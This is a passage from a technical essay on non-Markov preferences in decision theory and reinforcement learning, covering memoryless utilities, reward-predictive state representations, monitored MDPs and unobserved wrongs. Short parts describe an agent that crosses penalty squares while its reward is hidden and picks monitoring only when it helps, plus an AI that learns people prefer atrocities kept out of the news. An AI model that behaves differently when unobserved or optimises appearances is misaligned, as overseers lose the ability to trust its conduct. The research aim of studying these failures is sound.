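An argument that Bowling and colleagues use for a related lemma shows what this says about utilities. Suppose there is a best continuation and a worst one. Any other continuation c is exactly as good as some lottery that gives the best with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q. The agent ranks all lotteries the same way after h and after h′, so q is the same in both cases. The utility of c after either history rises in a straight line with q, which means that the two utilities are straight-line functions of each other. For all histories in the same class we can therefore write

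V(h, c) = a(h) + b(h)v(c), with b(h) > 0,

where V(h, c) is the utility of h followed by c, and v is the same for the whole class.

This formula distinguishes the ways a past fact can matter. If the fact changes only a, the concern is *separable*, meaning that it adds the same amount to every continuation. If the fact changes b, it raises or lowers the stakes. If no formula of this kind exists, the concern *interacts* with the choice. For the faithful survivor, b would have to be −2/3 after a promise, which would reverse his ranking.

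It also explains why memoryless agents can act optimally without remembering the past. The best c maximises a(h) + b(h)v(c). Since a(h) is already fixed and b(h) is positive, this is the same as maximising v(c). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this reasoning to prove that an agent with memoryless preferences always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as long as the values of infinitely long lives converge.

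| Requirement, relative to the minimal predictive state | Regretful | Defiant | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the end state only | no | no | no |
| Sum of rewards on states | no | no | no |
| Sum of rewards on transitions with observations | yes | no | no |
| Memoryless preference | yes | yes | no |

The defiant survivor passes the last test only narrowly. Suppose giving to the hospital also costs him a legal fee of 4, with or without a promise. After a promise, the hospital is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and he prefers it to the club. Without one, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and he prefers the club. His preference was memoryless only because the promise doubled the value of everything he still cared about. A separable concern doesn't have this weakness, because any fee comes off the same option in both cases.

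Memorylessness also requires more than ranking sure outcomes the same way regardless of the past. Suppose a library is added to the options. Without a promise, the hospital is worth 3, the library 2 and the club 0. After a promise, they are worth 6, 5 and 0, so the ranking is the same. Now consider a lottery that funds the hospital with probability 3/4 and the club with probability 1/4. Without a promise, the lottery is worth 2.25, more than the library. After a promise, it is worth 4.5, less than the library. Anyone with these preferences needs to remember whether there was a promise to choose between the lottery and the library.

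Past facts can interact with each other as well as with choices. Someone might not mind making one promise but hate having made two. Making the first promise changes how he ranks continuations, because those with another promise become worse than those without one. This happens even if he has no control over who asks him for promises. The switch whose first activation earns a reward has the same structure. The axiom counts such preferences as non-Markov because it covers every lottery over continuations, including those that nobody will offer the agent.

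What doesn't matter is how strongly the agent cares. Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom, which says that a good enough chance of something better can always compensate for a small risk of something worse. Utilities then become lists of numbers that one compares like words in a dictionary, first entry first, and memorylessness yields

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where e is an event, r(e) is a list, and Γ(e) is a matrix in place of the multiplier. Now imagine a survivor who thinks that no amount of good could ever make up for having made the promise. He can put −1 in the first entry of the reward for "promise" and +3 in the second entry of the reward for the ward. His concern outweighs everything else in his life, but it is still separable, and on day 2 he gives to the hospital without needing to remember anything.

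Shakerinava and colleagues also allow *terminal* events, after which the agent is indifferent to everything that follows. If public readings cost nothing, a gap in the year 400 would be terminal for the trustee of the thousand-year book. Strictly speaking, the trustee's ranking still depends on the past, because the gap turns a preference for readings into indifference. But a trustee who forgot the gap and kept holding readings would lose nothing, so the trustee has to remember it only if readings cost money.

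### Every preference has a reward, but not a Markov one

Bowling and colleagues approach the same requirements from the *reward hypothesis*, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, according to which all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They point out that this is trivially true if rewards may depend on history. Take any utility function u over histories and define the reward for a transition t after a history h as

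r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The rewards along a life then add up to the utility of that life minus the utility of the empty history. For the faithful survivor, the step that ends with a new ward earns −2 after a promise and 3 otherwise. But calculating this reward can require a complete memory of the past. Like Shah's utility functions over trajectories, this representation fits every agent, so we learn nothing about a particular agent from the fact that it fits. The interesting question is therefore when the reward can be Markov.

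Their answer is an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(γ(t)+1) (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) B ∼ 1/(γ(t)+1) (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) A,

where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. In terms of utilities, this reduces to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of two histories A and B must shrink the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. If B is the empty history, with utility 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). By the Markov reward theorem, preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have a utility function of this form.

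To apply the axiom to the survivors, let t be the promise, A the hospital and B the club, with values of 3 and 0 when nothing precedes them. For the regretful survivor, the difference after a promise is 1 − (−2) = 3, so γ = 1. For the faithful survivor it is −2, so γ would have to be −2/3, which violates the axiom. For the defiant survivor it is 6, so γ = 2. This exceeds the limit of 1, but every life in the model begins with day 1, so only the ratio between the "promise" and "no promise" cases matters. We can therefore value the hospital at 6 when nothing precedes it, which makes γ equal to 1 for "promise" and 1/2 for "no promise".

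Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ is 1 everywhere, and to memorylessness if γ must be positive but has no upper limit.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that the theorem also relies on assumptions about how preferences between policies relate to preferences between outcomes. For example, Bowling and colleagues take an agent to prefer one policy to another if, from some point onwards, it always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice but only one among many. The theorem therefore establishes which goals a Markov reward can express under one set of conventions, and it gives no reason to think that other goals are defective.

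### Memory without promises

Some agents need to remember inert facts for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Abel and colleagues describe a task with two states and two actions in which the only acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Suppose someone painting two rooms has white and green paint and wants the rooms to differ, but doesn't care which is which. A Markov reward that makes both "white then green" and "green then white" optimal has to make each colour optimal in each room, so two white rooms are also optimal. The obvious remedy is to remember the colour of the first room. Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could express only some of the sets.

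Risk aversion can have the same effect. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses whichever number it did not receive, its total is always 1. An agent that values a policy by subtracting more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, which it can follow only if it remembers what it received first.

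*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which each objective is Markov but their combination isn't. Each day an agent either works or plays. There is one state, so nothing the agent has done affects what it can do next. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves this. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces this by a tenth. The agent's combined objective is the sum of the two.

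| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| play forever | 1.00 |
| work forever | 3.00 |
| play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent uses the same calculation every day, it will get the same answer each time, keep putting off work, and end up with the worst plan in the table.

To follow the best plan, the agent must keep using the weights it had on the first day. Under those weights, play counts for half as much on the second day as on the first, and work counts for 0.9 times as much. Working from the second day onwards is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68. The agent should therefore work on the second day, although it was right to play on the first, when it was in the same state with the same options. Its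 ranking of continuations depends on the day, which the state omits.

Pitis proves that this isn't a quirk of the numbers. Suppose the combined preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, is indifferent whenever every objective is, and is *dynamically consistent*, so that what the agent wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its value is then a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of the two objectives and γ is that of the combination, consistency from one day to the next requires

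w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ.

Since neither weight is zero, such a combination exists only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal. If they differ, the weights can instead depend on history, with each weight multiplied by its own discount factor after every step. The state then needs one extra number per objective. In the example, tracking the date would be enough, because neither discount factor depends on the agent's actions. In general they may, and the extra numbers then carry information about what the agent did.

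This result weakens the suspicion that non-Markov preferences are somehow irrational. The procrastinator gets into trouble by ranking continuations the same way every day, but the faithful survivor never changes his mind. Before day 1 he would plan to give to the club if he makes the promise and to the hospital if he doesn't, and on day 2 he wants to do exactly that. He satisfies what Bowling and colleagues call *sequential consistency*, which requires that if one way of continuing a possible history is better than another, it stays better once that history has become certain. They think this condition, which follows from the independence axiom but doesn't imply memorylessness, is much harder to reject than that axiom.

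Pitis has reservations about dynamic consistency, because over a long period it lets the preferences of the first day decide everything, and later generations may reasonably object to carrying out their ancestors' wishes. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the weights gradually drift back to their starting values. The objection is a reason for an agent to give less weight to its past preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent could do without memory, since the compromise also requires keeping track of the weights.

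### Whether a separable concern is idle

The regretful survivor is the best evidence that concern for an inert fact can be Markov. The obvious objection is that on day 2 he does exactly what he would do if he had no regrets, so it is unclear in what sense he cares about that fact.

Abel and Ho's premise makes this objection serious. They argue that the numbers in a utility function have no meaning of their own, and that two utility functions mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences. After a promise, the regretful survivor assigns −2 to the club and 1 to the hospital, while someone without regrets assigns 0 and 3. Both rank every lottery between the two gifts the same way, so the regretful survivor's loss of 2 seems to mean nothing.

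It does mean something for an earlier choice. Suppose that on the evening before day 1 the survivor can move to the far end of the beach, where his friend can't ask him for anything. If q is the probability of a promise, the regretful survivor expects 3 − 2q. Moving away reduces q from 1/2 to 0 and raises his expectation from 2 to 3, so he would move if the inconvenience lowered his expectation by less than 1. Someone without regrets expects 3 in either case and would stay. The defiant survivor expects 3 + 3q and would sit next to his friend to make being asked more likely.

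That last choice doesn't show that the defiant survivor cares about stakes. He might just enjoy having made a promise, which would be a separable concern worth +3. To test this, suppose the money will go to the club unless a lawyer intervenes, and the survivor must instruct the lawyer before day 1. The lawyer will secure the money for the hospital either if there is a promise or if there isn't, but not in both cases. The regretful survivor expects 0.5 from either instruction, so he is indifferent, as is the man who just enjoys promises. The defiant survivor expects 3 from telling the lawyer to act if there is a promise and 1.5 from the other instruction, so he prefers the first. Additivity rules out this preference. If we replace "promise" with "no promise" in both lotteries, they become identical, so an additive agent must be indifferent between the original two.

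When the survivor makes these choices, the promise is still a possible future observation. Once the promise is in the past, he still thinks his life is worse for it, and if he is ever shipwrecked again with another dying friend, he will keep his distance. This counts against the reply that his concern was about the future all along and no longer exists after the promise.

Haskell's test requires a larger state even for the regretful survivor. Two histories count as equivalent only if every continuation is equally good after both, so they can differ even if the agent ranks the continuations in the same order. The regretful survivor values the hospital at 1 after a promise and 3 otherwise, so his state has to include the promise. Haskell wants a state from which one can evaluate entire lives, and that evaluation depends on how much someone has already lost. A state that only has to guide choices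 can leave out past losses.

The objection is harder to answer when no earlier choice was possible. A man may regret that a stranger broke a secret promise a century before his own birth. He could never have done anything about it, and if the regret is separable, it will never affect what he does now. Pitis noticed a similar difficulty in earlier work, writing that "an agent only ever chooses between prospects originating in the same state", and resolved it by imagining a choice made behind a veil of ignorance, before the agent knows which state it will start in. We can similarly ask the man which century he would choose to be born into, other things being equal. His answer would be evidence of what he cares about, but anyone who thinks preferences are dispositions to make real choices can dismiss it.

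The regretful survivor is also a limited example, because philosophers who discuss the desert island usually have the faithful survivor in mind. Keeping a promise means letting it affect what one does, and the faithful survivor's preference fails all four requirements, though only for a while. Suppose the model continues to a third day, on which he chooses between tea and coffee. By then he has either kept his promise or broken it, and any pride or shame he feels changes the value of both drinks by the same amount. His concern has become separable, and his choices no longer depend on remembering the promise. He needed to remember it only until he gave the money away.

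## What an agent loses by planning from the predictive state alone

In the two-day model, the faithful survivor earns 1 less on average if he can't remember whether he made a promise. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, Baisero and Amato measured losses of this kind on larger problems. They compared the plans of an agent that had full information with those of an agent whose state was built only to predict observations and omitted something its reward depended on.

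### Describing the present by its predictions

Planning researchers often model the world as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves it to a new hidden state, produces an observation, and earns a reward that depends on the action and the hidden state. The agent can't see the hidden state, but it can keep a *belief* b(h), which lists the probability of each hidden state after history h. A correct belief is enough for prediction and planning. But someone has to guess what the hidden states are, and this is hard to learn from data.

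In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed replacing hidden states with a *predictive state representation*, which describes the present by the probabilities of a few tests. In their example, a system has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already at the far right, and 0 otherwise. The chance that a reset will produce a 1 is 1 just after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and continues to fall towards 0.2. As in the Even Process, remembering a fixed number of recent steps isn't always enough to predict future observations, but two numbers always are: the chance of a 1 if the agent resets now, and the chance if it floats once and then resets.

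To find out which tests are necessary, one starts from a POMDP and writes down, for each test q, its *outcome vector* u(q). This lists the probability that the test succeeds from each hidden state. The probability of the test after history h is then an average weighted by the agent's belief:

p(q | h) = b(h)ᵀu(q).

If the outcome vector of one test is a weighted sum of the outcome vectors of others, the test's probability is the same weighted sum of their probabilities, so the agent need not store it. A *core set* is a largest possible set of tests with no such redundancy. Littman and colleagues prove that it never has more members than there are hidden states. The columns of the *outcome matrix* U are the core tests' outcome vectors, and the predictive state is the list of the core tests' probabilities, p(h)ᵀ = b(h)ᵀU. This list fixes the probability of every other test, so two histories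 have the same p(h) exactly when they are predictively equivalent, which makes p(h) a numerical label for the minimal predictive state.

Littman and colleagues left out rewards because they considered only how to predict a system, not how to control it. Later researchers who used predictive states for planning either assumed that a suitable reward could be computed from the predictions or added the reward to the observations.

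### Which rewards the predictions can express

The expected reward for action a after history h, R(h, a), is the average of a's reward across the hidden states, weighted by the agent's belief. Baisero and Amato's Proposition 1 is that in some POMDPs, no function f of the predictive state p(h) and the action, linear or otherwise, satisfies f(p(h), a) = R(h, a) for every history.

The proof uses a world with many hidden states and only one possible observation. Every test is certain to succeed because nothing else can be observed, so the predictive state never changes. The agent's belief about the hidden state can still change, and its expected reward can change with it. Suppose an agent in a sealed room has a switch for a lamp in another building and earns a reward for each minute the lamp is on. If it knows whether the lamp was on at the start, it can always tell from its own actions whether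 the lamp is on now, but this knowledge doesn't help it predict anything it will see.

Theorem 1 identifies the rewards that a *linear* function of the predictions can express. Write the rewards as a matrix R with a row for each hidden state and a column for each action. The predictions can express them exactly if and only if every column of R is a weighted sum of the columns of U. To see why, let W be a matrix of weights on the core tests. The reward computed from the predictions is b(h)ᵀUW and the true one is b(h)ᵀR, so the two agree for every belief when UW = R. The converse holds if the agent's possible beliefs are varied enough. (Baisero and Amato assume only that every hidden state is reachable, which isn't quite sufficient. If two hidden states give the same predictions and the agent always considers them equally likely, it can use the average of their rewards without ever being wrong.)

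The problem can therefore arise only when there are fewer core tests than hidden states, although this compactness is one of the main attractions of predictive states.

### The load/unload corridor

Baisero and Amato's main example is a corridor of five cells. The agent can move left or right, and it observes "loading" in the leftmost cell, "unloading" in the rightmost and "travel" in between. It gets a reward of 1 for picking up a load at the left end, which it can do only if it is empty, and a reward of 1 for dropping a load at the right end.

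There are ten hidden states, because the agent can be loaded or empty in each cell. Whether it is loaded makes no difference to how it moves or what it observes. Once it has visited either end, it is loaded exactly when the last end it visited was the left one, so the hidden state records which end that was. As with the faithful survivor's promise, an earlier event determines what a later act is worth.

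Five core tests are enough to predict everything in the corridor. The table shows whether each test succeeds from each cell, and the results are the same whether the agent is loaded or empty.

| Core test | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left, "loading" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: right, "travel" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: right, "unloading" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
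| D: right, "travel", left, "loading" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: left, "travel", right, "travel" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding and subtracting these rows can produce any reward that depends only on the cell, but no reward that also depends on the load. Nonlinear functions wouldn't help, because the agent's predictions can be the same when its rewards differ. An agent that has just arrived empty at the left end is about to earn 1. If it then stays there for another step, it earns nothing more, but its predictions are the same at both moments.

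One can only approximate the reward. Baisero and Amato choose the weights that minimise the squared error, counting all hidden states equally. Two hidden states that give the same predictions each get the average of their rewards. The approximate reward is therefore 0.5 at each end of the corridor, whether or not the agent is loaded, and 0 elsewhere. In the table's terms, it is ½(B + C + D − A − E). (The paper lists the weights in a different order from the tests.) With the same averaging, the faithful survivor's gift to the hospital would be worth 0.5 with or without a promise, so he would break every promise he made.

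This changes the best plan completely. Rewards in this problem lose 5% of their value with each step of delay, and it takes four steps to cross the corridor. The following values are for an agent that has just arrived at an end with a reward due:

| Plan | True reward | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| keep crossing the corridor | 1/(1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 5.4 | 0.5/(1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 2.7 |
| stay at this end | 1 | 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 |

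An agent that follows the approximate reward therefore goes to one end and stays there.

### How much the agents lost

Baisero and Amato then compared planners on problems from the research literature. Of the 63 they examined, 8 failed the condition in Theorem 1. In each, the largest error in the approximate reward was at least half the size of the largest true reward. They could compute stable plans for 6 of the 8, and ran each plan 1,000 times for 100 steps. The table gives average returns under the true reward.

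| Problem | Planning from beliefs | Planning from predictions | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| load/unload | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| heaven/hell | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| paint | 3.3 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| stand-tiger | 49.2 | 0.0 | −122.3 |
| parr | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the corridor, the agent that plans from predictions earns half as much as one that moves at random, partly because it pursues the wrong goal. Its plan scores 9.1 by the approximate reward, while random movement scores 4.0 and the plan that is really best scores only 2.6. Poor memory can't be the whole explanation, because moving at random requires no memory. An agent that turned back at the ends and otherwise moved at random would cross the corridor every 16 steps on average and keep earning rewards.

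Baisero and Amato describe such failures as catastrophic, which is fair for the corridor and heaven/hell. But in parr the agent loses less than a tenth of the possible return, and in line4-2goals it loses nothing. Paint and stand-tiger fall in between, because the agent gains nothing but avoids the heavy losses of acting at random.

The figure of 8 in 63 is also an upper limit on how often the predictive state lacks the necessary information, because Theorem 1 covers only linear functions. For example, an agent might pick one of three coins, which land heads never, half the time and always, and toss it once. It wants to pick the fair one. No linear function of the probability of heads is high for the fair coin and low for both others, so this reward fails the condition. But the predictive state still contains the information the agent needs, because the probability of heads identifies the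 coin.

The experiment can't settle whether a reward *should* depend on an inert fact. Baisero and Amato take the reward in each problem as given and score every agent by it, so an agent that plans correctly for that reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as any other. Their results measure how much the other agents lose. Someone who thinks that rational preferences must be functions of the minimal predictive state could reply, without contradicting the results, that the corridor's reward was defective. But they would have to say this about a very ordinary task, in which the agent only has to collect goods at one place and deliver them to another.

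### Predicting rewards as well

The repair that Baisero and Amato propose is a *reward-predictive state representation*. In place of tests it uses *intents*, each of which is a test q followed by one more action a. The value of an intent is the probability that the test succeeds, multiplied by the expected reward for the final action if it does:

r(qa | h) = P(q | h) R(hq, a).

Intents can also cover ordinary predictions if we add an imaginary action ζ that always has a reward of 1 and that the agent can never take. The value of qζ is then the probability of q. One can search for a core set of intents in the same way as for core tests, and again it never has more members than there are hidden states. The corridor needs nine numbers instead of five. On all six problems, agents that planned from these states did as well as those that planned from beliefs, apart from small random variation.

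An earlier fix treated the reward as one more observation. Baisero and Amato object that designers often have access to rewards during training but not afterwards, and that an agent which sees its rewards can use them as clues. An agent in the corridor that didn't know whether it was loaded could find out by checking whether it had just earned anything. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) includes past costs in the agent's history for this reason. In a reward-predictive state, rewards affect which histories count as the same, but the agent doesn't observe them. Critics may still ask whether we assume what the agent wants when we define its state partly by rewards.

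A third repair is to give the agent external memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied an early version of the corridor in which only unloading earned a reward. They let the agent set and read one external bit, which is enough to solve the problem because the agent only has to remember which end it visited last.

### Later work

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) cites Proposition 1 as formal proof that the original predictive states can fail to predict future rewards. Its own classification of states treats predicting the next observation and predicting the expected reward as separate conditions.

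They also prove a result that limits the problem. Suppose that an agent's state z is enough to predict its own next value z′, and also enough to compute Q(z, a), the best total return available after taking action a. One can then recover the expected reward by subtraction, as

Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)],

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next action a′. The corridor shows why this works. An agent that has just arrived empty at the left end and one that is already loaded there will be in the same situation after their next move, so the values of that move differ by exactly 1. A state that gets both values right has to distinguish the two agents. The danger is therefore greatest for systems that learn their state from observations alone. Ni and colleagues list some that do, including Ha and Schmidhuber's World Model of 2018, in which rewards play no part in training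 the component that encodes the state.

Other papers choose definitions that prevent the failure. *An Empirical Study on the Power of Future Prediction* (2024) assumes that the current observation determines the reward. This rules out the corridor, where the observation "loading" sometimes comes with a reward and sometimes doesn't. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) requires a state to predict the reward at each step, among other outcomes.

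*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) instead lists the ability to predict and the ability to determine losses as separate requirements on a state. *VJEPA* (2026), which concerns learned models of the world, proves that a predictive state is sufficient for control whenever the task's cost is a function of that state. These works support the distinction between predicting observations and predicting rewards, but none repeats Baisero and Amato's survey, so they don't show how often the distinction matters in practice.

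## Wrongs that nobody observed

The castaway heard himself make the promise, so with a good enough memory he could always take it into account. But an unobserved wrong may never have entered the agent's history. For example, a businessman may once have cheated an employee who never noticed. An agent can have exactly the same history whether or not he did. If the agent thinks the world in which he cheated is worse, its utility isn't a function of the minimal predictive state, or even of the whole history.

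To call this preference non-Markov understates the difficulty. State augmentation can't help, because the agent has nothing to remember.

It can still choose by expectation. If z is the latent fact and u(h, z) is the utility of a complete history h when z is true, the agent can use

U(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. This is a function of history again. According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, such a replacement preserves the expected utility of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. It doesn't preserve regret, which is how far an agent falls short of one that knew the truth from the start. Under U, even the informed agent gets a score that ignores what it knows. So U is enough to guide the agent's choices, but what the agent cares about is still u.

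Whether U depends on inert facts is a further question, and the answer varies with how the agent's history bears on the wrong.

### A risk taken knowingly

Suppose a factory owner can pour a barrel of waste into a river. With probability 0.3 this will make a stranger downstream ill, a harm of 10, and the owner will never find out whether it did. The expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he can subtract 3 from his reward when he pours. He will then choose safe disposal if it costs 2 but pour the waste if safe disposal costs 4. Afterwards he can forget the barrel, because nothing he does later changes the expected harm. His concern is separable, like the regretful survivor's, and an ordinary Markov reward on his action can represent it.

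The charge is also right if evidence turns up later. Suppose that after pouring he has a 1/4 chance of hearing a rumour that raises the probability of illness to 0.9, and that hearing nothing lowers it to 0.1. The average is still 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.3. He has a reason to remember the barrel only if he could do something for the stranger, or if the harms don't add up linearly. For example, if one barrel causes the illness with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.8, the first barrel adds 3 to the expected harm and the second adds 5. An owner who can dispose of waste safely for 4 should then pour the first barrel but not the second, so he has to keep count even if the river always looks the same.

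In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) study a similar problem in reinforcement learning. A household robot spills water while its owner is out, and the floor dries before the owner returns. They argue that the spill is still undesirable. In their model, every action earns a reward, and a separate process, the *monitor*, determines whether the agent sees that reward. Because the reward is for the spill itself, it can be Markov. The alternative is to treat the owner's later reaction as a delayed reward, but the owner won't react if the floor has dried. Parisi and colleagues say this approach also requires either a non-Markovian reward or a state that captures long sequences of actions.

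An agent must not treat a hidden reward as a reward of zero. In one example, an agent earns 2 for moving from one place to another and loses 10 for moving back. If it asks for monitoring only in the profitable direction and counts the hidden loss as 0, it calculates a gain of 2 per round trip when it actually loses 8.

Parisi and colleagues also tested learning methods on a 3×3 grid with a goal worth 1 and penalty squares worth −10. At any step, the agent could give up 0.2 to see its reward. When it counted hidden rewards as 0, it walked across the penalty squares without seeing its reward and chose to see it only on its way to the goal. When it learned nothing from steps with hidden rewards, it chose to see its reward everywhere. It found the best policy when it averaged the rewards it had seen for each action in each square and used these averages whenever the reward was hidden.

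This works because the agent can see every reward at some point. The factory owner's figure of 3 needs a similar basis, such as studies of people who live beside polluted rivers. But a table of averages doesn't help with an action that nobody has monitored, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that having to see every reward limits where the method applies. Parisi and colleagues ask whether a robot whose owner never watches it water the plants could learn from washing dishes that spills are bad. The robot would have to recognise that the two spills are alike, as the factory owner has to recognise that his river is like the ones in the studies.

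### Evidence that predicts nothing else

Suppose the businessman is dying, and the probability that he cheated the employee is 0.5. On day 1 he makes a remark to his executor that sounds like a confession with probability 0.9 if he cheated and 0.1 if he didn't, and otherwise sounds like a denial. On day 2 the executor can send the employee some money, which costs 1 and is worth 4 if the employee was cheated. The employee suspects nothing and will send the same thank-you note in either case, and no other evidence will ever appear.

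| What the executor remembers | Probability of the wrong | Value of compensating | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a confession | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 | 0 |
| a denial | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 − 1 = −0.6 | 0 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1.0 | 0 |

An executor who keeps a record of the remark pays after a confession and does nothing after a denial, earning an average of ½ × 2.6 + ½ × 0 = 1.3. If he plans from the predictive state, which pools the two histories, his best policy is to always pay, which earns 1.0.

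The wrong is latent, but the remark is recorded and makes no difference to future observations. The executor's preference is therefore non-Markov relative to the minimal predictive state, for the same reason as the faithful survivor's. Unlike the survivor, the executor never learns whether he was right. On average, one in ten of the people he compensates after a confession was never cheated.

He only needs to remember whether the probability of the wrong is above 1/4, the point at which compensation is worth its cost, and can forget the exact words. If the two remarks had left him with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, he would pay in both cases, and a record would be of no use to him unless the cost rose above 2.4.

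*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* calls rewards that depend on both the predictive state and the observed history "semi-instrumental". An agent can estimate such a reward by experiment, but if it forgets the history, it may never be able to do so again. The essay also warns that any policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward, the same problem that Shah's construction raised for utility over trajectories. This is a reason not to infer much from the existence of such a reward, but it doesn't justify the executor in throwing away his evidence.

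### Why beliefs can be finer than predictions

The executor's memory can be a *belief state*, like the planners' beliefs in the previous section. It is (0.9, 0.1) after a confession and (0.1, 0.9) after a denial. Whatever the executor does, each later observation is equally likely whether or not the businessman cheated, so every belief gives the same predictions.

In the corridor's notation, beliefs b and b′ give the same predictions when (b − b′)ᵀU = 0. Here b − b′ is (0.8, −0.8), and the two entries in each column of U are equal, so the product is zero. Equal beliefs always give equal predictions, so a belief state is at least as fine as the predictive state and sometimes finer. This is also why the predictions in Proposition 1 of *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* can fail to determine the reward.

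Rosas and colleagues prove that an agent can update its beliefs from the latest action and observation alone. Beliefs can therefore serve as a state, and the executor's expected reward depends only on them. Merging beliefs that make the same predictions recovers the minimal predictive state, as it does for any predictive model. This merger loses no predictive accuracy but lowers the executor's expected reward by 0.3.

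A belief about the *present* state of the world may not be enough either. By day 2 the businessman's accounts may have burned and everyone who knew about them may have died, so that the world is now the same whether or not he cheated. The executor then needs a belief about the past. Rosas and colleagues define such *retrodictive* beliefs, which give the probability of each initial state given everything observed since. They note that these beliefs can't always reproduce the right predictions, so someone who cares about the past and also has to plan may need both kinds.

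### A wrong on which no history bears

If the businessman dies without saying anything, and the executor can observe nothing else relevant, the probability of the wrong is some constant p after every history. When the executor can't do anything about the wrong, it lowers the expected value of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't affect his decisions. When he can pay compensation, doing so is worth 4p − 1 whatever he has observed. In both cases, his preference is memoryless relative to the minimal predictive state. The most thoroughly hidden wrongs are therefore the easiest to reconcile with that state, because there is no evidence about them for the agent to forget.

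Choosing p is difficult because experience may provide no evidence about it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example in which an agent has two hypotheses about which of two actions earns a reward. The actions lead to states that look exactly alike, so no amount of experience can favour either hypothesis, and the agent can only act on its initial probabilities.

One way to avoid relying on p is to assume the worst. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call a problem "unsolvable" if the agent can never observe some of the rewards. Of all the problems the agent can't tell apart from its own, they take the one in which every unobservable reward has its lowest possible value and look for the best policy there. In their illustration, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and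 going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The agent assumes the snake is there and goes up for the gold, even if the left actually holds the treasure.

Under this rule, the executor's choice depends on how he describes his concern. If he counts compensation as a benefit of 4 when the wrong occurred, paying could leave him at −1 while doing nothing always gives 0, so he does nothing. If he instead counts an uncompensated wrong as a loss of 4, which compensation removes, paying always gives −1 while doing nothing could give −4, so he pays. The second description differs from the first only in that it subtracts 4 if the wrong occurred, whatever he does. That subtraction doesn't affect which option maximises expected utility, but it can change which option an agent that assumes the worst will choose.

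### Caring about latent variables

Ordinary people also care about facts they don't observe. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most human values concern latent variables in people's models of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about how these things really are, not only about their own estimates. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. An agent's choices reveal only part of such a preference, because they depend on its estimates and can't show how much it values things its actions don't affect.

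Wentworth's main example shows what goes wrong when an AI confuses a fact with its appearance. The AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds. The person gives a very low rank to worlds with mass graves in the news, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person would rather genocides stay out of the news.

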